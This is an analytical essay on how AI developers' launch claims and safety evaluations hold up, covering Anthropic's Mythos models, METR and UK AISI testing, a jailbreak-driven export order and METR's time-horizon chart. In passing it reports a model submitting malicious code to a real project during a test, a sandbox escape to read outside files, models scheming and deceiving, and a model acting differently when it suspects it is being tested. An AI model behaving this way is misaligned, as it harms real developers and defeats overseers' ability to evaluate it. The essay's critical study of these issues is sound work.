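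Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also examined the model's internal activity for unvoiced suspicion. An investigator reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored how clearly the model's internal belief that it was being tested had influenced a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 scored in the upper half of the scale in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than UK AISI's, which may explain much of the gap between 43% and 96%.

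cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. It's tempting to assume that suspicion always improves behaviour, but Mythos 5 may be a counterexample. During the UK AISI evaluation in which it submitted malicious code to a real software project, the model reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it nevertheless appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may take more liberties.

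Researchers can directly study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests and found that misbehaviour increased in some cases. A similar experiment on the sandbox scenarios could narrow the range between zero and 77.5%.

Anthropic has written more bluntly about the limits of safety evaluations outside its product headlines. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In a post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging", and called the field "unsettled science".

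### What "tested by" covers

Outside testers can correct for some of a developer's bias, and naming them makes a launch look more trustworthy. How much trust their involvement justifies depends on the terms of their work.

METR (2026) published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on launch day, with a note on independence. METR did the work without payment and drafted the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version for the system card. Readers can't compare the published text with the draft, though Anthropic may have changed nothing important.

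METR had limited evidence to work with. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. An evaluation on those terms can still be useful, but a reader who sees "independent evaluation" might assume that the tester produced most of the evidence.

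An evaluation can also cover less than readers expect. Also in September, METR spent ten business days studying whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It wrote that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies, and that the summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. Many readers would take "tested by METR" to mean that METR had checked compliance, alignment, or both.

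Timing was another problem for Mythos 5.2. METR's observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", a finding that could be used in advertising, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. By launch day, METR had published a broader assessment of research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

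Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a risk threshold for autonomy. He cited the broader assessment, in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The summary in the system card couldn't settle the dispute, because METR had less evidence when it wrote the summary than it did later.

Developers sometimes control publication as well. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR had accepted this in exchange for sensitive information about how OpenAI trained the model. The agreement made the evaluation better informed but gave OpenAI a veto over the report.

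Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In 2025, Apollo had advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published both judgements in its system cards, and released a later version of Opus 4.

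The government institutes don't certify models either. UK AISI wrote when it was new that its evaluations did not aim to designate any system as "safe". Its hacking tests often allow internet access and run without the developer's safeguards, to find the most a model can do. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI said that the models it had tested were not commercially available in that configuration. These tests' results are therefore little evidence of how well the safeguards on the finished product work.

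The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They called their findings preliminary and noted that their time and resources were limited. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, routinely states in its publications that naming a commercial product does not imply a recommendation or endorsement.

Anthropic says on its transparency page that it may fund third-party evaluations. The page also lists an external certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company can meet it and still release a model that behaves badly.

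Even with these limits, outside testing finds problems that a developer might have missed or kept quiet. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos 5.1 system card that an external partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI took part again for Mythos 5.2 and produced the 96% figure, which complicates the launch message more than any other figure.

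### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals have the opposite bias, since they gain from finding faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could examine how the models themselves behaved.

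Neither company's results favored its own models on every test. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following the correct instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to make models invent facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. A customer's choice between them would depend on whether a wrong answer or no answer did more damage.

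Both companies cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The exercise covered models already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so they would not have helped anyone decide whether to buy the newest model.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations. Each company looked cooperative but had to accept published criticism from a competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than most launch claims.

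### The race to the top and crash ratings

Anthropic openly argues for this kind of competition. It describes its aim as a "race to the top" in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the point is "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy", rather than for Anthropic to be the good guy. The public still benefits from a company's safer practice after rivals copy it and the company loses its advantage.

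There is some evidence that one developer's safety practices lead rivals to adopt similar ones. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to dangerous abilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that November, so Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause. Prompt injection is probably a better example of competition on safety, because successful attacks harm customers directly and an outside company can run the same test on rival products. Competition over sandbox escapes seems less likely while each developer designs its own scenarios and its models treat those scenarios as likely tests.

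Car safety ratings have a longer record. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers redesigned their cars and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

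The ratings led manufacturers to make real improvements, mostly in the areas the institute measured. Something similar may happen with AI. Resistance to prompt injection looks good in a launch chart, and developers have worked hard on it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported a less marketable finding, that the model was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

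The car institute has two advantages over AI testers. It can check its ratings against road deaths, whereas the worst AI failures have so far been too rare for a similar check. Cars also don't normally detect when they are being tested, although Volkswagen programmed some of its diesels to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

The institute also buys many of its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and decides what to measure. For example, it began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and soon required a rating of good or acceptable for its top award. An AI tester can also buy access to a model once it is on sale, but a different model may respond to the tester's prompts, as Fable 5's testers discovered.

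## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld because of its test results

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Developers usually include test results in a launch post to persuade people to buy the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) used them to explain why most people couldn't buy it, and critics soon called that explanation advertising too.

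### The announcement and the terms of access

Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". In a few weeks, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run the line containing a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

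Anthropic couldn't describe the unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document almost always changes the code. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April, though this doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

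An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to attack a system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was concerned about the model finding flaws, but was most concerned that it could turn them into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble a complete one. The paper gives this as a primary reason for the restricted release.

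Anthropic's own rules didn't require the restriction. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quoted the system card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links Anthropic's safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities. The restriction was therefore a judgement that Anthropic could reverse at any time, and outsiders had no published threshold to check it against.

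The first users included 11 outside launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Once the free credits, worth up to $100 million, ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

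A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions: Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for general sale. It had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards, and the public waited nine weeks for one.

### What outsiders could confirm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and published its results about a week after the announcement. As the first section described, the model took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared attacking such a poorly defended network to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI also gave the model isolated hacking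 puzzles, and it solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025.

On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts and had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

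The difference between three successes and two does not justify ranking one model above the other. Even if both models had the same one-in-four chance of completing the attack on each attempt, their totals after ten attempts would differ about four times in five.

UK AISI returned to both models in May. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on the corporate network in three of ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview in six. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. But only the new Mythos version had also completed the industrial network, so it may well have been ahead. The institute's separate hacking puzzles had become too easy to show by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same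 once the institute removed a limit on how much text it could process.

None of these tests checked Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws in real software. VulnCheck, a security company, looked at Anthropic's public record of disclosures five months into the programme. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the record, so nobody outside the company can check most of them. Developers had fixed 202 of the disclosed findings, and the record listed 245 as withdrawn. The low number of fixes doesn't show that the rest are imaginary, because Anthropic had already said in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that people could no longer verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as AI found them.

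| What Anthropic said | What outside evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The model was far ahead of earlier ones at hacking | UK AISI found a clear improvement, with an average of 22 of 32 attack steps against 16 for Opus 4.6 |
| It could carry out attacks without human help | UK AISI confirmed this for small, undefended networks |
| It could surpass all but the most skilled humans | UK AISI didn't compare it directly with people |
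| It had found thousands of serious flaws | Developers had fixed 202 after five months, and most of the rest remained undisclosed |
| Rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up | UK AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable after 23 days |

The tests provided stronger evidence for Anthropic's claims about what the model could do than for its claim about how long rivals would take to match it. The second claim mattered commercially, because customers who expect rivals to catch up next month have less reason to seek special access. It also mattered to defenders, who were planning for a much longer head start than they got.

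### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast, Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had an obvious interest in the matter, and OpenAI had a similar arrangement, selling GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and giving versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders.

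Bruce Schneier, a security technologist with no rival model to sell, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His evidence included UK AISI's GPT-5.5 result and an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model, which he had cited in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). But the smaller model needed more help from its user, and Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview needed almost none. Schneier's objection to Anthropic's refusal to release details of its findings was stronger.

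Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, also called the announcement a "PR success", and told Scientific American that many of his colleagues thought the model was "pretty much more of the same". He pointed out that alarm benefits security companies, which sell protection, as well as Anthropic, and that corporate security executives have good reason to mention the worst case, since they may be blamed if it happens.

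A more political charge is that Anthropic exaggerates danger to get rules that suit it. Economists call this regulatory capture, which usually means that an established company supports requirements it can afford and smaller rivals can't. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He said this in October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, so the original accusation can't have been based on it. He was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

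An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This makes it less likely that the company invented its concern to promote one model, but it doesn't address Sacks's objection to the whole campaign. The same report quoted Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. Her argument, which applies even if every warning is sincere, was that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as deaths in war.

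Some of the reaction was favorable. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) described Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, brief the government and help companies patch their software as "public-spirited". Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* took a position between the critics and the supporters, arguing that Anthropic believes its own safety arguments and that this is why they work so well for the business. If that's right, outsiders will learn little from asking whether the company was sincere, and more from asking what it gave up by withholding the model.

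### What withholding a model costs

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, addresses that question. It borrows the idea of costly signals from international relations and describes four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can incur a sunk cost at the start, or instalment costs for as long as it keeps its word. It can also incur a reducible cost, which it may recover later.

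One example in "Decoding Intentions" is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper treats the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It is more critical of OpenAI, arguing that the rush to copy ChatGPT drowned out the company's own efforts to signal caution.

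Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and he was worried because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said that he had misled other directors to try to push her out over the paper, but that the board had already been discussing his removal. The paper probably added to the conflict without causing it. Altman's reaction suggests that a company can lose something valuable when an insider calls its competitor more careful.

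How much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview is harder to say. A company that withholds a model can use the same computers to sell another one, so it doesn't lose all the income the new model would have brought in. Roughly:

net cost per month = n × (a − b) − p

Here n is the amount of computing the new model would use, a is the monthly profit from each unit of it, b is the monthly profit from using that unit for an older model, and p is what the company gains each month from restricted access and publicity. Suppose n is 100 units, a is $5 million and b is $4 million. Withholding the model loses $500 million a month, but the older model earns back $400 million, so the net cost is $100 million before counting p. If p is also $100 million, withholding the model costs nothing, and a careless developer would do it too.

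If the company has idle computers, b is zero for those machines and the sacrifice is much larger. Stratechery described an industry in which the supply of computing couldn't meet demand, which suggests that b was high. Mythos Preview's price also suggests this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, and Mythos Preview cost much more. If that higher price reflected the expense of running the model, Anthropic might have struggled to serve the general public in April even if it had wanted to.

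Anthropic also made restricted access a product. It planned from the start to charge Glasswing participants once their credits ran out, and in October 2026 it moved the participants into the top tier of a three-level access programme for security professionals. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because the company valued them at the price it had set for its own product.

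Anthropic seems to have lost sales by withholding the model, though. The announcement also reported the highest scores of any model on several tests of ordinary programming. Many companies with no interest in hacking would have paid for such a model, but for nine weeks they had to use Opus or go to a competitor. The Wall Street Journal reported that by late April the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access, so the decision to keep withholding the model after that is weaker evidence of the company's own restraint.

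OpenAI gave up much less when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. That February it announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no paid product that GPT-2 would have improved, so the delay cost it few if any sales, and the warning brought far more attention than a research paper normally gets. Two graduate students also weakened the restriction in August by publishing their own copy of the full model.

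Anthropic had more specific evidence for withholding Mythos than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, a difference that people missed when they dismissed Mythos as a repeat of GPT-2. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, pointed out that OpenAI had acted as a general precaution, without knowing what effect its model would have. Anthropic could show particular flaws, and a government institute had tested Mythos within days.

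OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests in September 2026 is a better example of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Anthropic had withheld a model for being too good at something customers want. Few customers want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI's reason did little to advertise its product. OpenAI also held the model back while Anthropic was selling strong ones.

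But it is also uncertain how much shelving the model cost OpenAI. A deceptive agent that ignored its instructions could have driven customers away, in which case shelving it was ordinary quality control. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 ready by November, so it gave up a few weeks of sales at most. As the Associated Press noted that September, both companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed money from investors.

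### The order that took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the United States Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice.

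Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identified two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the department hadn't explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few countries justified restrictions on every foreigner. It also doubted that prompting a model and getting an answer counts as an export. One of Anthropic's customers had already made similar arguments in a lawsuit.

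The practical reason for the government's order seems to have been a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* instead traces the order to a technique published on X on 10 June. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and the company took part in the talks, but the government never published its own account.

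Amazon's part in this was awkward because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sold competing models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported two explanations from analysts: Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, or may not have minded seeing the market leader suffer a setback.

Anthropic ran the same requests on other models, and less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model from the previous year. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result from its own comparison. But dozens of security executives supported its general point in an open letter, calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

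If other models could do the same, Anthropic's own warnings are one plausible reason the order covered only its models. A jailbreak is more alarming when people believe the model behind the safeguards is exceptionally capable, and Anthropic had spent two months telling them it was. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so every claim about Mythos's hacking skill was also a claim about what a jailbroken Fable might do. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the models' "reported offensive capabilities" gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis. Most of those reports came from Anthropic, with some support from UK AISI's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview.

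Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Two weeks after the order, however, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. This was a request rather than an order, but officials were evidently worried about more than one company. The Commerce Department didn't cite Anthropic's warnings, so their influence on the decision is an inference.

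The episode weakens the simplest form of the marketing charge, that Anthropic described the model's danger only to sell it. Any such plan backfired, since the company's best product was off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic also had to argue that a particular jailbreak was minor after months of arguing that the underlying abilities were dangerous. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak may expose only a small part of what a model can do, but they are hard to explain to an official who has heard mainly about the danger.

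Anthropic also objected to the way the government had acted. It said it still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Critics could reply that Anthropic had asked for government control and then objected when the government exercised it.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic, the filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's product announcement reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which gave the company a government endorsement to cite at the end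 of a dispute over a safety failure.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to use and was easy to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than a company's reputation, although the companies writing it also sell the models it would be used to judge.

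## METR's time-horizon chart as an argument for investment

Critics of the Mythos announcement could point to a commercial motive, because Anthropic sells the models whose dangers it describes. METR is a non-profit that developers name as an outside tester at launches. It has no model to sell, but investors have used its best-known measurement as a growth chart, even though METR designed it to track a danger.

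A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that capable systems could develop weapons on their own, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Many developers had promised to match their safeguards to their models' abilities, which required measuring those abilities. Ordinary benchmarks were little help over long periods, because a test that challenged GPT-2 in 2019 was far too easy for a model from 2025, and GPT-2 would have scored zero on a test designed for the newer model.

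### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. These times come mainly from professionals with about five years' experience, who spent 2,529 hours on the tasks. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. Each model tried each task about eight times.

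Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is an S-shaped logistic curve, and it crosses 50% where t equals h. An invented model with a time horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would do this well:

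| Time a person needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A company that can accept one failure in five should give this model one-hour tasks rather than four-hour ones. If it needs 99% reliability, the formula gives a task limit of under two and a half minutes.

Real models show a similar gap. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

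Nobody has properly measured the 99% time horizon. One of the paper's main authors estimated in a January list of common misreadings (METR, 2026) that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. On Ord's curve, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of 77 minutes at 80% and three and a half minutes at 99%.

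### The trend and the error bars

When METR first published the chart in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Extrapolating this trend, they expected a model to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029.

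Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times when it doubles every seven months. If the faster rate continued from 27 hours, models would reach one working month in about September 2027, nearly two years ahead of the original projection.

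The estimates for individual models are much less certain than a line on a chart suggests. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The person who wrote METR's list said he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6, weeks later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

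METR had too few long tasks. By its estimate, only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that tasks were already scarce in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours and METR had just 14 tasks in that range.

With so few tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the result a lot. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores on them were probably genuine. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which lowered it to nine hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had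 flattened the fitted curve, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon and leaves the slope much the same. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is only a year at the current rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

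Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder for models than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so the result gives no reason to dismiss the growth since then.

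### Sequoia's bet on the curve

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital featured the chart prominently in *2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay for company founders. The essay defines artificial general intelligence as "the ability to figure things out" and declares that it has arrived, in the form of agents that can work through long tasks. Sequoia calls the performance of these agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It cites METR's seven-month doubling and infers that agents should be able to work reliably by 2028 on tasks that take human experts a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

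The essay also lists AI products that customers could already "hire", including Harvey as a law firm associate and XBOW as a computer security tester. Sequoia had invested in both companies, so it stood to gain if readers believed the forecast.

Sequoia was more careful about reliability than its dates suggest. It started from about 30 minutes of reliable work, far below METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. If that length doubles every seven months, half an hour in January 2026 becomes an eight-hour day in May 2028, after four doublings.

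The century figure is harder to defend. A hundred years of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, and METR had no task longer than 30 hours. The METR author called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve working with other people. It's also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, since a model could match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

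Sequoia's main example is an agent that spends 31 minutes searching for a job candidate, following several false leads and drafting an email to the best prospect. METR instead measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and a model may finish a four-hour task in a small fraction of that time. Recruiting also has little in common with the software tasks behind METR's chart. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

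Even in software, tasks that take people a long time aren't necessarily hard for AI models, and automating them won't necessarily save much money. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, and found that the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it. METR's human times also come from people new to the task. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held more widely, a "four-hour" task would take an experienced employee between 13 and 48 minutes.

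The savings also depend on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a person charges $400 for a four-hour task. A model with a four-hour horizon attempts it for $20, and someone spends an hour checking the result, at $100. Half the time the model fails and the person has to do the whole task anyway, which adds $200 on average. The total is $320, a saving of 20%. If checking takes two hours, the total rises to $420, which is more than the person would have charged to do the task without the model. METR's author makes the same point about research, where estimating the benefit of AI requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking.

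### Other readers of the chart

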